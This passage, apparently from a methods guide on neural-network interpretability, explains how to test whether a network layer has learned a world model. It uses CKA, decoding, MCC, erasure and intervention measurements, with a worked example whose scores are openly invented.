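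High DCI scores do not guarantee that an edit will change only one property either. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and used sparse autoencoders to extract features from two language models. Changing the top feature for a property often changed several other properties, although high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness scores had suggested that it would change only one. Completeness was low, with each property generally spread over about ten features. To show that a variable can be controlled separately, the researcher has to record how each edit affects all the other variables.

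### Criteria for a world model

The criteria of Li and colleagues give these measurements an order. They first require that a simple function, from a class fixed in advance, map the activations to the state of the world. Held-out R² tests whether a linear function can do this. Repeating the regression on the raw input then tests whether the network learned the state or whether a linear function could already recover it from the input.

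The comparison with the input matters even when the input records only one quantity. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Takens that, under mild conditions, 2d + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are enough to reconstruct a system of d variables that evolves over time. A network that receives such a window of measurements may therefore hold the whole state simply because its input did. Li and colleagues suggest a random function of the input as a further control when the input and layer differ greatly in width.

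A world model is *emergent* if no simple function computes it from the output. If the arm's output is the cup's position, that position is not emergent, and finding it in the last layer is unsurprising. A world model is *causal* if its state predicts some aspect of the output, including after an intervention. Li and colleagues give the example of a network in which a single unit tracked the sentiment of product reviews. Fixing the unit at 0 made the network write negative text, and fixing it at 1 made the text positive. A world model is *causally complete* only if its state determines the whole output, which the sentiment unit's state does not. A world model can also be *local*, holding only for some states of the world, so researchers who claim recovery should state which inputs the claim covers.

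### A worked judgement

The scores in the next table are invented for the worked case, in which a network guides an arm to the cup. The case has 2,000 inputs, 512 units and ten independent standardised variables.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA with Z, debiased | 0.93 |
| CKA with shuffled inputs | 0.00 |
| CKA of untrained networks | 0.35 |
| CKA of the raw pixels | 0.31 |
| Held-out linear R², nine variables | 0.97 to 0.99 |
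| Held-out linear R² for the same nine, from pixels or untrained networks | at most 0.40 |
| Held-out linear R², knife's position | 0.00 |
| Held-out nonlinear R², knife's position, from the layer | 0.01 |
| Held-out nonlinear R², knife's position, from the pixels | 0.95 |
| MCC | 0.64 |
| CKA after erasing the cup's position | 0.87 |
| CKA after erasing the knife's position | 0.93 |
| Shift in the arm's reach after moving the encoded cup by 10 cm | 9 cm |
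| Shift after a random edit of the same size | 0.2 cm |

The CKA of 0.93 is far above all three controls, so the layer's resemblance to Z is real and mostly a result of training. For independent standardised variables, this score implies an average R² of at least 0.86 on the inputs used for the fit. All ten variables could have an R² of about 0.86, or nine could be recovered nearly perfectly and one not at all. Only a score above 0.949 would rule out a completely missing variable.

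The separate R² values show that a linear decoder reads nine variables almost perfectly and the knife's position not at all. The nonlinear decoder also fails on the knife's position, which is evidence against the layer storing it along a curve. The same kind of decoder succeeds on the pixels, so the input contained the position and the decoder was capable of finding it. The position can't be inferred from the other nine variables, because the designer drew all ten independently. The best explanation is that this layer has lost the knife's position, though an earlier layer or a part of the network that bypasses this one may still hold it.

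An MCC of 0.64 is well above the noise level of 0.08 but too low for each unit to encode a single variable. If the knife's best match is a chance correlation of 0.05, the other nine average about 0.71, as expected if each unit mixes two variables equally. The network has therefore recovered nine variables up to linear mixing. MCC alone can't show how the variables are mixed, since several units could also share one variable.

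The erasure results agree with the decoding results. Erasing the cup's position lowers CKA, while erasing the knife's position leaves it unchanged, as expected if the network doesn't represent the knife's position. The unchanged score would be weak evidence on its own, because CKA also barely changes when the erased variable is present but weakly represented.

The edit shows that the network uses the encoded position of the cup. The arm moves 9 cm of the predicted 10 cm, compared with 0.2 cm after a random edit. Nobody has edited the other eight decodable variables, so we don't know whether the network uses them. A paper could claim that training produced a layer from which nine of the ten variables are linearly decodable, and that the network uses one of them to guide the arm. It could not claim that the layer recovered the environment's variables, because the layer has no information about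 where the knife is, despite the CKA of 0.93.

The next table covers other combinations of results, using the same reasoning. "Decodable" means that R² on held-out inputs is high and above the level for shuffled data.

| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High CKA, no scores for single variables | The layer's main directions resemble those of Z. Individual variables may be missing. |
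| High CKA, one variable not decodable even nonlinearly | The layer holds the decodable variables. It has probably lost the other one, unless they determine it. |
| Low CKA, all variables linearly decodable | The layer holds all the variables, with uneven amplitudes or unrelated content. |
| Low CKA and linear R², but a nonlinear or sparse decoder succeeds | The layer holds the variables along a curve or in superposition. |
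| Variables equally decodable from the input or from untrained networks | The layer holds the variables, but there is no evidence that the network learned them. |
| High linear R², low MCC | The layer holds the variables, but spread over several units or mixed together. |
| High linear R² and MCC on inputs with independent variables | Single units hold single variables, up to order and scale. |
| Variable decodable, but edits along several well-chosen directions fail | The layer holds the variable. There is no evidence that the network uses it. |
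| Edits change the output as the simulator predicts, and control edits do not | The network uses the variable on the inputs tested. |
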